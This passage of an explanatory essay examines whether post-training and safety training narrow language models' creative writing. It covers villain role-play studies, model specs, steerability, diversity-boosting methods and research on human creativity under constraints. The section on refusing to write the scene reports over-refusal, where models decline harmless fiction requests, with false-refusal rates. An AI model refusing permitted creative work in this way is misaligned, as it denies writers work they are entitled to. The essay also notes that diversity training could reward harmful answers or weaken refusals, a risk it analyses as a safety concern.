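| No safety data | 0% | Nothing | How much variety is lost without safety training |
| Rising doses | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | Nothing | Whether more safety data means less variety |
| Ordinary replacement | 0% | The same number of answers about, say, cookery | Whether any other data would have the same effect |
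| Uniform replacement | 0% | The same number of near-identical harmless refusals | Whether the cause is the sameness of refusals or their subject |

Safety examples differ from ordinary ones in subject, and they contain many refusals that sound alike. The uniform replacement imitates only the second property. For example, a developer could train the model to reply in nearly the same words whenever someone asks for a live train time that it can't look up. If these replies reduced the variety of stories as much as real safety data did, the developer could solve the problem by writing more varied refusals, without relaxing any safety rule.

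The researchers would also have to vary the SFT and preference stages separately. Safety examples in SFT teach the model particular replies, while safety comparisons in preference training teach it to favour one kind of reply over another. The comparisons could have a larger effect because the preference-training objective amplifies small preferences. Each version would need several training runs with different random starting conditions, since chance alone can push a model towards one answer.

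The teacher models that write the example answers can also pass on the effects of their own safety training, so the "no safety data" version would not really be free of those effects. The cleanest solution is to use only answers written by people. A cheaper one is to use the same teacher answers in every version and accept that the experiment measures only the effect of adding safety data directly.

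For the test, the models would write many stories from each of a large set of harmless prompts, such as a first day at work or a lost umbrella. The researchers would measure how much the stories from each prompt differed in meaning, and readers who didn't know which model wrote each story would remove the incoherent ones. A second set of prompts would call for stories about murder, betrayal or war. Comparing the two sets would show whether safety data narrows all fiction or only fiction on dark subjects.

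In Olmo 3, post-training cut the number of distinct stories per batch by 4.3, from 6.9 to about 2.6. If a version trained without safety data also scored about 2.6, safety training would have contributed almost nothing to the loss. If it scored 5.0, the safety data would account for 2.4 of the 4.3, more than half. The second premise would then be largely right, provided that the replacement data didn't have the same effect.

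### Villains and selfish characters

The case against safety training is stronger when it concerns what models write about, because developers use safety training to limit certain subjects on purpose. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants are worse at playing bad characters than good ones. They took scenes from a large collection based on fiction and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, is at the top, and the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon is at the bottom.

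The test used 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model received a description of a character and a scene, along with an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. Another language model then looked for moments when the character behaved out of keeping with the description, and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity of all lapses, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character spoke. A character who spoke six times and had two lapses, with severities of 2 and 3, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 3.1. The average scores fell at each moral level:

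| Moral level | Average score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

The pattern was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the character. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help, and average scores for villains were slightly lower with reasoning.

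Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety alignment, but most of it came when characters stopped being well-meaning. Training a model to be helpful and agreeable could have this effect even if no one had trained it to avoid harm. If the main problem were that models avoid harmful content, one would expect a large drop between egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm, and villains, who do. That drop was only 0.09. Yi and colleagues include helpfulness and honesty in "safety alignment", so their explanation may be right under that definition, but it doesn't show that training models to avoid harm caused the decline.

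One of their examples fits this reading. In a fantasy story, two scheming rulers meet outside a tower, each hoping to outwit the other. Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, turned the meeting into a shouting match with insults, threats and shoving. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, wrote a tense exchange of hints and false smiles, which suited the characters much better. The weaker scene was the more violent one, so a reluctance to write violence can't explain why it was weaker. Claude seems to have had trouble writing deceit. Yi and colleagues suggest that training may penalise deceptive language more heavily than plain aggression.

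Yi and colleagues also compared the penalties for different traits. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, hypocrisy, deceitfulness and selfishness all had penalties above 3.5. But individual traits don't always follow the pattern of the averages. Loyalty, which is usually a virtue, had a penalty of 3.43 even among moral paragons, about the same as manipulativeness among egoists. Among villains, its penalty was 3.74, higher than that of any trait Yi and colleagues single out, although only 23 of the villains had it. Some traits may be hard to show in a short scene.

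The scoring has weaknesses too. A deceitful character may act kindly to win someone's trust, and a model acting as judge could mistake this for a break in character, which would lower the scores of the characters who did worst. The bonus for speaking could also affect the results. A character who spoke three fewer times would lose 0.45, slightly more than the gap between flawed characters and egoists, but would also have fewer chances to make mistakes, so the net effect is unclear. It would be useful to know whether human readers saw the same decline.

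Yi and colleagues tested only finished assistants, not their base models, so we can't tell whether post-training caused the difference or whether selfish characters were harder from the start. Villains may have been harder partly because they were rare, making up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection. But egoists made up 27.5%, more than moral paragons, so rarity can't explain the trouble with them.

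Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety training are especially bad at playing villains. They cite the Claude models, which ranked near the top for general conversation but no higher than tenth of eighteen for villains. However, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored lower than any Claude model, and the researchers had no measure of how much safety training each model had received. The ranking suggests that a model can be good at conversation and bad at playing villains, but it doesn't establish the reason.

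Despite these doubts, assistants in 2025 were probably worse at writing selfish and malicious people than kind ones, and safety training quite plausibly contributed. The experiment on safety doses could test this directly if the models also played Yi and colleagues' characters. This weakness matters for fiction, but it is a different problem from repetition, such as the recurring lighthouse. A model could have either problem without the other, for example by writing a hundred different stories whose villains are all too nice.

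### Refusing to write the scene

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests to write a scene, which researchers call over-refusal. Makers of safety data know this can happen by accident, so one team added harmless "Write..." requests to its data. Without them, a model might have learned to be wary of short writing requests in general.

Janiak and colleagues found few false refusals on everyday instructions. On familiar instructions, the SFT version falsely refused 1.2% of the time and the DPO version 1.4%. The highest rate among the four preference-trained versions was 5.2%, for PPO on instructions from a new source. But the researchers had to limit how far training moved the PPO model from its starting point to keep its rate this low. When they loosened that limit, false refusals rose steeply. The amount of over-refusal therefore depends on how far a developer lets training change the model,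 as well as on the safety examples.

These low rates may not apply to dark fiction. Few everyday instructions involve murder, and a request for a scene in which a poisoner prepares the dose resembles the harmful requests in safety data much more than a request for a cake recipe does. A model has to recognise that the fictional setting changes the request's purpose.

The standard developers use to judge harm can make this harder. Janiak and colleagues told their judge to mark an answer down if it "Describes, promotes or glorifies any form of cruelty or harm". The instructions made no exception for fiction, so, taken literally, they would count against *War and Peace*. The standard is reasonable for evaluating responses to harmful requests, which is how the researchers used it. If a developer used the same wording to reward or penalise stories, the model would learn to avoid describing cruelty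 even in a story that condemns it.

### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, is much more permissive than that. In *sharing the latest model spec*, which introduced an earlier edition, the company said that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarised that edition's rules on content. Only sexual content involving minors was prohibited outright, and models were not to edit or translate it even if the user supplied it. A second category, restricted content, included sensitive personal data and information that could help someone do harm, but models could still work on such content if the user provided it. Erotica and gore belonged to a third category, which models could write in appropriate contexts.

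Rules like these allow a crime novelist to write about a murder, with a cruel poisoner and a victim who suffers. They would probably exclude a working recipe for the poison, because a reader could use it outside the story, but most novels don't need one. On paper, then, the restriction on fictional topics is fairly narrow, and it depends more on whether the text could cause harm in the real world than on how dark the subject is.

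In October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, which reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found the two similar in practice, with the most serious limits unchanged. The freedom to write about dark subjects has therefore probably survived, but the new edition emphasises judgement over detailed rules, so more borderline scenes may be left to the model.

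The new edition changes more about style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that the model would follow users' preferences more closely. Mowshowitz regrets some of the cuts, which included instructions to be curious and to love humanity, because he considers these more than matters of style. Fewer default rules on tone could help a novelist. Users can also override many of the remaining defaults by asking.

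But a published rule describes what a company wants, and training may produce something else. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage quoted by KIberblick, that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A model may refuse a permitted scene because the request resembles something in its safety data, or make a villain too polite although no rule requires it. The novelist can't fix either problem by reading the rules, but she can tell the model that the scene is fiction, describe the villain more fully and try again.

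## Whether the ability is lost or only the default has changed

If an assistant that usually sets its stories in lighthouses writes a good one set in a laundromat when asked, it shows only default collapse. If its stories return to the coast whatever setting the user requests, it has also lost steerability, and the fourth premise is true of it.

A model can also be hard to steer without any default collapse. For example, a base model may set sixteen stories in sixteen different places and still ignore a request for a happy ending. Dierking and colleagues point out that neither problem implies the other. Most studies of variety use neutral prompts, so they measure only the default, not what a model would write if asked for something else.

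### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues measured both properties while they trained models to favour one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question, about tolerance of uncertainty, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of each dimension, and held back about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

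They tested the copies repeatedly during training. To measure the default, they asked each question neutrally. To test steering, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it when answering, then did the same with the other side. To test recognition, they described a side and asked which of the two answers expressed it. A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model got both sides right, so a model that always picked the same answer would score zero.

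With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all test questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even if they had leaned the other way before. At the start of training, they could take either side when prompted to. This ability weakened as training continued, and when they failed to follow the prompt, they gave the trained answer. DPO and RLHF also changed the default and weakened this ability, which declined more when the researchers reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

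When a model fails to take the other side, it may not recognize which answer fits that side, or it may recognize the answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues found mostly failures of recognition. Recognition fell at about the same rate as steering, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition failed. On a smaller set of questions, the models recognized the right answer but didn't give it.

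The researchers then took the Llama 3.1 copies whose steering and recognition scores had fallen almost to zero and trained them on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, both scores were above 90% on the test questions, though the models largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests the one-sided training had made the distinction hard for the models to use but hadn't erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts were similarly worded, so practice on recognition may have directly improved steering. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that losing recognition caused the loss of steering.

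### From values to stories

This experiment concerns values rather than stories, and its results are easy to overinterpret. Each question had two clear sides, and the training always rewarded the same one. Real post-training also rewards models for following instructions, which should keep them steerable. Dierking and colleagues say they didn't design the setup to describe released assistants.

Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the loss for open-ended writing. When the models answered in their own words, steering kept working for longer. Some copies that no longer picked the opposing answer from a pair could still argue for it, although this ability also declined with further training.

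Rewarding one kind of answer consistently enough can plausibly make a model worse at producing the other kind on request. If judges always preferred consoling endings, a model might eventually write poor bleak ones even for a user who wanted them. Assistants' trouble playing selfish characters looks like an example, since they had been prompted to play them. But nobody has tested whether the assistants can recognize what a selfish character would do.

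*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of released Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt. In one kind of task, a model sees some of a person's survey answers and must predict the next. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate than the base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. On tests of general knowledge and skills, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so the decline was not a general loss of ability.

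This could matter to a novelist who pastes in three pages of her own prose and asks the assistant to continue in the same style. Her pages may influence the assistant less than they would a base model, though the assistant is much more likely to follow a plain instruction such as "set this in a laundromat". Post-training can therefore make a model easier to steer with instructions but harder to steer with examples.

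### Asking for several answers at once

A user may want more variety without having a particular alternative in mind. For this, Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting technique called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a familiar joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied set when the user asks for a range of jokes.

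One of the prompts asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". When asked for one story at a time, the model kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised the average distance in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with ordinary prompts. Human judges also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

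| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for several at once. Similarly, the assistants in West and Potts' test avoided repeats when asked for ten numbers at once. Asking for several stories made almost no difference unless the prompt also mentioned probabilities, and even then the improvement was modest.

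Asking for probabilities may not matter much on other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for every answer, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with a version that asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. But these were factual questions, and the table above suggests that results differ for stories.

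The most useful test of the fourth premise followed one model through the Tulu 3 recipe. On poems, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, it fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it was about 30% after DPO, or two thirds of the base model's score. Since both scores after DPO came from the same model, it must have kept the ability to produce much of the variety missing from its ordinary answers.

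Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge quality, and asking for several answers lowered its ratings somewhat. The drop was smaller in larger models, which also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. In the larger models, quality improved when the researchers spread the requests over several turns or had the model reason first.

### Prompts and settings that do little

Other simple remedies have worked less well for stories. D K and Hatzel compared stories by asking which of two was closer to a third. They showed each model all the stories written so far and asked for one as different as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories still resembled other models' stories far more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 noticeably helped only the version of Olmo 3 trained with SFT alone. The versions with preference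 training barely changed.

These findings are compatible with the success of Verbalized Sampling. D K and Hatzel's method shows only which story is closer, so a model's stories could become much less alike and still be closer to one another than to a person's. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance itself, which would show such a change. The prompts also differed, and "Write something different" specifies what to avoid but not what to write instead. In other work, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing the prompt or sampling settings was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code, and Karouzos and colleagues recovered little variety by making Olmo 3 skip its reasoning.

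A more forceful method changes how the program picks each token. Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, had a model answer a prompt twelve times to find its usual ideas and phrases. Their program then generated a new answer while lowering the scores of words from those phrases and of tokens that a smaller, weaker model also favoured. This increased the distance in meaning from the usual answers by 85% to 167%, without retraining.

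The push needed strict limits, such as a rule against very unlikely tokens. Without them, perplexity (a measure of how hard text is to predict) was about 54,000, compared with 23 with them. Stronger settings made answers less relevant to the prompt and, beyond a certain point, no more original. In a small study, 11 of 16 regular AI users said they would use the strongest version for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for ordinary output.

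The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that an assistant has lost everything outside its usual range. A better prompt or a change in how the program picks tokens can recover much of the missing variety, at least in poems. But about a third of the base model's variety in poems did not come back, and stories improved less than jokes did. Many of the models that Sorensen and colleagues tested also became harder to steer with examples after post-training. Post-training seems mostly to change the default, but also to reduce flexibility somewhat.

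### Training for variety

Users shouldn't have to know a special prompt, so several teams have tried to change the default. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how developers choose the pairs for preference training. Developers usually pair a model's highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one. The paper's method, DivPO, instead uses the most unusual good answer as the preferred one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one. A threshold sets how far below the best score an answer can fall and still count as good.

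When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, a model trained with DivPO was 74.6% more diverse than one trained with ordinary DPO, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. The diversity gain was smaller when the original Llama assistant wrote a one-paragraph story from each list. At the same threshold, the stories based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, with a quality score 2% lower. A looser threshold gave 30% more distinct words and a score 7% lower. These diversity measures count words, so they don't show how much the plots differed. The Llama assistant's wording became more varied without extra training because it received more varied ideas. This is further evidence that a model may be able to produce more variety than it does by default.

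Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used complete stories from Reddit, where several people often answer the same prompt. They kept the usual DPO pairs but multiplied each pair's influence on training by how much the preferred story differed from the others for its prompt, so an unusual story counts for much more than an equally popular one that resembles the rest.

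Their best model, with eight billion parameters, came close to the human stories in variety of meaning and was slightly behind them in variety of style. Its quality score was only slightly below that of GPT-4o, which had been prompted to avoid repeating itself. In one prompt, a man who has just become king is trembling, and his lover asks what is wrong. GPT-4o wrote about nervous new rulers and a nervous new manager. The trained model wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage, and a child who discovers while diving that the family hunts sea spirits. The last story is hard to connect to the prompt.

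In blind comparisons of four stories from each model, judges always found this model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's. They thought it had the best story 68% of the time, against 24% for GPT-4o. However, the judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so they couldn't assess the prose. When the new method was compared with ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories, judges found its set more diverse 62% of the time and DPO's 26%, with no significant difference in quality. Ordinary DPO on these stories had already produced more variety than the commercial assistants, so much of the benefit probably came from training on many people's answers to each prompt. When the researchers used at most four stories per prompt, quality fell, and correcting this removed some of the added variety.

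These models started from base models, so they show that developers can avoid much of the narrowing, not that they can reverse it. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, tried to widen existing assistants. They trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the difference between the assistant's parameters and the base model's:

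new model = base model trained on fiction + s × (assistant − base model)

A higher s (between 0 and 1) makes the model follow instructions better but can undo some of the variety gained from the fiction. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded sets of stories that differed in genre, style, tone and names, but only if each story met a minimum standard of quality. Diversity averaged more than 9% higher than with other methods, and quality stayed about the same.

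### Setting a target

Instead of rewarding difference in general, a developer can decide how often each kind of answer should appear. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the usual RLHF objective when a model's mix of perspectives moves away from a chosen target. If ordinary RLHF would give perspective s a share p(s), and the target share is q(s), the best solution gives it a share proportional to

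p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

where α runs from 0, which ignores the target, to 1, which matches it exactly. Suppose that RLHF would leave one of two perspectives with 1% of the answers, and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, its share rises to about 9%, and with α at 0.9 to about 39%.

In a preliminary test, the researchers rewarded a Llama model for taking one side on one cultural dimension and set a target mix of sides for another. The model moved towards the rewarded side on the first and towards the target mix on the second. They have not yet shown that the method preserves steerability.

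For fiction, the categories are hard to choose. The method changes how often each category appears but not the mix of answers within it. If a developer required half of all stories to take place in cities, every city story could still be about the same laundromat.

Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by training on examples of the whole range. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, puts many outputs from the same source in random order and trains a model to predict each one from those before it. Because many different outputs could come next, the model predicts best when its probabilities match how often the source produces each one. On tasks from sources left out of training, the resulting models usually adapted to examples as well as base models did, and sometimes better.

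Training methods designed to preserve diversity can also fail to prevent the kind of sameness that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that both became more uniform even with these methods. Researchers usually evaluate such methods with measures of wording or average distance in meaning, and a set of stories can score well on those even if every story moves from grief to quiet acceptance.

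### Effects on safety

Prompting appears to be the safer remedy. Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling did not make models less safe, although asking for unlikely answers could in principle bring back harmful ones that safety training had made rare.

Much less is known about the training remedies. Neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues report tests on harmful requests among their main results. Chung and colleagues trained base models only on Reddit stories, so the training included no examples of refusals. A developer would have to add safety training before releasing such a model, and no one has measured how much of the new variety would remain afterward.

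DivPO could reward harmful answers if a developer applied it to every kind of request. An assistant nearly always refuses to explain how to make a poison, so an answer that does explain it would be unusual. If the reward model scored that answer as helpful enough to pass the threshold, DivPO would select it as the preferred answer. Using DivPO only on requests for fiction would avoid this direct effect, but the training might still change how the model responds to other requests.

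Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's approach has a different risk. The difference between an assistant and its base model includes the effects of safety training, so adding back only part of it may weaken refusals too. They also screened their fiction for toxic text, which is sensible for a model that many people will use, but such screening could remove some villains along with the abusive text.

A variety target that applies only to certain kinds of prompt may be easier to combine with safety training. In Dierking and colleagues' method, a language model first checks whether a prompt concerns the chosen dimension, and the penalty applies only if it does. A developer could therefore reward variety in stories about a lost umbrella but not in answers to requests for poison, provided that the model could distinguish a request for a crime scene in a novel from a real request for help.

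## When constraints help or hurt human creativity

Psychologists have tested how limits affect people's creativity by adding a limit to a creative task and having judges rate the results. Some limits raised the ratings and others lowered them. So a common defence of the restrictions on language models, that people often do better creative work under limits, doesn't hold for every kind of limit.

### What counts as a constraint

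Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, define a constraint as any externally imposed factor that limits creativity or innovation, such as a rule, a deadline or a shortage of money. Taken literally, this definition excludes rules that make people more creative, although their review describes many. It also excludes limits that artists set for themselves, which psychologists have studied too. Most researchers seem to use the word more loosely, to mean anything that narrows what people can use, do or produce in a task.

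Acar and colleagues sort constraints by the part of the work that they limit:

| Type | What it limits | Examples | Main routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The resources available | A deadline, a small budget, few materials | Motivation, thinking |
| Process | The steps people follow | Brainstorming rules, a formal procedure for developing products | Social relations, motivation |
| Output | What the result must contain, avoid or achieve | A required colour, a safety standard | Thinking, motivation |

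A sonnet's metre and a ban on a subject would both be output constraints, as would a rule against offensive content.

The last column lists how each type of constraint affects creativity. Motivation covers people's willingness to take risks and try things out. Thinking covers how they search for ideas and combine them. Social relations include trust, conflict and the fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues. The same constraint can help creativity in one of these ways and hurt it in another. For example, Acar and colleagues suggest that a tight deadline might sharpen people's thinking but leave them too little time to work together.

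### The inverted U

Acar and colleagues propose that creativity rises and then falls as constraints increase, forming an upside-down U. With no limits, people settle for the first solution that comes to mind, and firms with plenty of spare money grow complacent. A moderate limit turns the task into a challenge and pushes people to look further. A severe one leaves them without the time or materials they need, or makes them feel controlled.

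Severe output constraints also leave fewer ideas to combine. Ten ideas can form 45 different pairs, so a rule that leaves only four of those ideas reduces the number of possible pairs to six.

Studies may disagree because they test different parts of the curve. Suppose judges would rate work at 4 with no constraints, 5 with one, 6 with two, 5 with three and 4 with four. A researcher who compared no constraints with two would find that constraints help. Comparing two with four would show that they hurt, and comparing one with three would show no effect.

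The inverted-U theory of constraints and creativity is hard to test because almost any result fits it if researchers can decide afterwards where the peak was. A real test needs at least three levels of the same constraint and a prediction about which level will produce the most creative work.

The evidence for the curve also varies by type of constraint. It is strongest for input constraints, such as firms' spare resources or the time pressure that employees reported. Several of the studies of these that Acar and colleagues reviewed measured a range of levels and found a peak in the middle. For process constraints, they cite a study in which marketing programmes were most creative with a moderate amount of formal planning. For output constraints, which are the closest to rules about what a writer may write, the evidence for a curve comes from qualitative case studies of engineers and research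 teams. Case studies can describe a team with too many requirements, but they can't locate a peak or rule out other reasons for the team's trouble.

For their review, Acar and colleagues searched leading management journals from 2000 onwards, found 3,901 publications, and kept the 145 with empirical evidence relevant to organisations. Many of these studies measured patents, research spending or new products. An emissions limit that leads a car maker to file more patents is very different from a rule that improves a poem.

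### The average across 111 studies

*(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 111 published and unpublished studies of constraints and creativity into one estimate. On average, constraints went with more creativity. This relationship was statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small.

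The relationship between constraints and creativity varied substantially with the type of constraint, the study design, whether the research was funded, and how researchers defined and measured creativity. Damadzic and colleagues conclude that the type of constraint matters less than psychologists usually assume, and that differences in method explain more of the conflict between studies. For example, if a rule leads people to produce fewer but better ideas, it will seem to hurt creativity in a study that counts ideas and to help in one where judges rate the best idea.

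The average effect can be positive even if the inverted U is correct. Experimenters mostly choose limits that participants can cope with in one session, so they may rarely test limits strict enough to reduce creativity. An average over 111 studies is therefore weak evidence about harsh restrictions.

Publication bias could also inflate the average, because positive results are easier to publish than null ones. Damadzic and colleagues included unpublished studies, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. In the related field of creativity training, Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) combined 169 studies in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations before they adjusted for publication bias and about 0.3 afterwards. Half of the studies had 53 participants or fewer. Research on constraints may not have the same problem, but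 many of its experiments are about as small.

### Two experiments with greeting-card rhymes

The experiments closest to the claim about poets are in *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016). The title refers to the children's book Dr. Seuss wrote after his publisher challenged him to use no more than fifty different words.

In the first experiment, 64 students at Rider University wrote two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday", "I am sorry" and "Feel better". The instructions asked for rhymes that were unusual and striking but also appropriate, and there was no time limit. In one block, each rhyme had to include a noun supplied by the experimenter: shirt, vest, dog, frog, doll, kite, drum or harp. In the other block, the students could write whatever they liked. Half of them did the block with nouns first.

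Three psychology students then rated the creativity of each rhyme from 1 to 10, without knowing the hypothesis or which condition the rhyme came from. After Haught-Tromp excluded five participants who hadn't followed the instructions or finished enough rhymes, the average rating was 5.18 with a required noun and 4.29 without one. The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment.

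One student who had to use the noun "vest" wrote "Your smile has the power to embrace me like a vest". Another student, who was given "Feel better" and no required noun, wrote "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better."

The order of the blocks mattered too:

| Order | Rhymes with a required noun | Free rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Required nouns first | 5.23 | 4.80 |
| Free rhymes first | 5.14 | 3.83 |

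Students wrote better rhymes without required nouns if they had first written rhymes with them. One of these students, when no noun was required, wished a friend would soon feel better than "a mouse with 1,000 lbs. of cheddar". Haught-Tromp suggests that these students may have kept looking for their own constraints after the experimenter stopped supplying them.

Practice at rhyming could also explain the result, because the better free rhymes came in the second half of the session. But practice didn't improve the rhymes with required nouns, which scored slightly lower in the second half than in the first. Practice also can't explain the difference between the two groups' first blocks in the table, where the students with required nouns scored 5.23 and the free writers 3.83. The headline difference of 0.89 therefore probably understates the benefit.

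The second experiment, with 48 new students, tested whether the effect depended on the experimenter choosing the nouns. Before the constrained block, the students wrote down the first four concrete nouns that came to mind, without knowing that they would have to use them. The results were similar. Across the 46 students whose data Haught-Tromp kept, rhymes using these nouns scored 5.13 and free rhymes 4.36, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Free rhymes again scored higher after the constrained block (4.6) than before it (4.14).

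Both experiments are well controlled, and the second largely replicates the first's result. It is less clear how far that result extends, because all the participants were students at one university, writing two lines at a time for course credit. The judges were also students, and they agreed only moderately, especially in the second experiment.

The required noun may also have raised the scores by itself. A birthday card that mentions a harp is unusual even if little thought went into it, and a judge who kept seeing harps and frogs could have guessed that the nouns were required. The carry-over effect is the best answer to this objection, since the later free rhymes had no required nouns and still scored higher.

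The judges rated how creative each rhyme was, but nobody measured how much the rhymes differed from one person to the next. If fifty students all had to put a frog in a birthday rhyme, each might write something better than a cliché, but many might still use the same idea, such as a frog on a log. The experiments therefore support the claim that a constraint can improve individual pieces of writing, but they don't show whether it makes a group's writing more varied.

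### Why freedom leads to clichés

Haught-Tromp attributes the benefit to how memory works. Ideas that people often encounter together become strongly linked, so thinking of one brings the other to mind. "Happy birthday" brings up cake, candles and presents before anything else. A person who is free to write anything will usually find a usable rhyme among these ideas and stop looking.

Acar and colleagues call the same tendency following the "path of least resistance", because remembering a known solution takes less effort than looking for a new one. Asking people to be original doesn't always prevent it, since Haught-Tromp had asked the unconstrained writers for unusual and striking rhymes too.

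When a rhyme must include a particular noun, the first idea that comes to mind is no longer enough. The student still thinks of cake, but the rhyme has to contain a frog, and no stock phrase connects the two. The requirement also narrows the search to birthday messages with a frog in them, which the student can explore more thoroughly.

Other experiments fit this explanation. Haught-Tromp summarises work by Finke, Ward and Smith in which people combined simple parts, such as cylinders and hooks, into new objects. Their inventions were better and more original when they had to make a useful tool. *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production* (Haught, 2015) reports an earlier pair of experiments in which people were given either a noun or a line drawing of the same thing and asked to write a sentence about it. The drawings, which specify more than a word does, led to more creative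 sentences. But they may have helped partly by giving people more details to write about.

### Blocking the habit and pointing elsewhere

If people use familiar ideas because they are easy, banning one may not be enough, since they may just turn to the next most familiar idea. Someone who can't mention cake in a birthday rhyme, for example, can still mention candles.

The psychologist Patricia Stokes argues that useful constraints come in pairs. *Selection, Constraints, and Creativity Case Studies* (Stokes and Fisher, 2005) presents a model in which one constraint rules out a reliable response and the other encourages a search for a less familiar one. Around 1905, for example, the Fauves, a group of French painters, replaced the closely matched colours of Impressionism with streaks of strong, unnatural colour.

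Stokes and Fisher argue that success makes people repeat whatever brought it, so a painter with a popular style can easily get stuck in it. They name three founders of Fauvism, Matisse, Derain and Vlaminck, and think only Matisse kept changing his work in novel ways. On this view, people need constraints more as they gain expertise, because they have more well-tried solutions to fall back on.

The American painter Chuck Close is the main example in Stokes (2014), *Thinking Inside the Tool Box*. As a student, Close had learned to paint like an Abstract Expressionist, with loose, improvised brushwork. He then ruled out abstraction, improvisation, colour and the brush, and instead made carefully planned black-and-white portraits with an airbrush. He used this tool, which commercial photographers used to remove blemishes, to show every pore. The painted faces were enormous, one of them nine feet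 high, and looked as harsh as police photographs.

When this style became a habit, Close used the same method to break it. He gave up black and white, the airbrush, and mixing colours. He painted a whole face in magenta, then painted over it in cyan and then yellow, imitating colour printing. Later he made visible the grid he had always used to enlarge his photographs, and filled each square with small, bright, abstract shapes.

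The case shows how a pair of constraints works, but it is weak evidence that such pairs cause creativity. Stokes chose a painter who succeeded, and artists who set themselves strict rules and produced dull work don't become case studies. Almost any change can also be described as a pair. A painter who switches from landscapes to fruit has precluded landscapes and promoted fruit, and Stokes describes the rules of tic-tac-toe in the same way. Stokes's model needs a way to predict which pairs will lead to interesting work.

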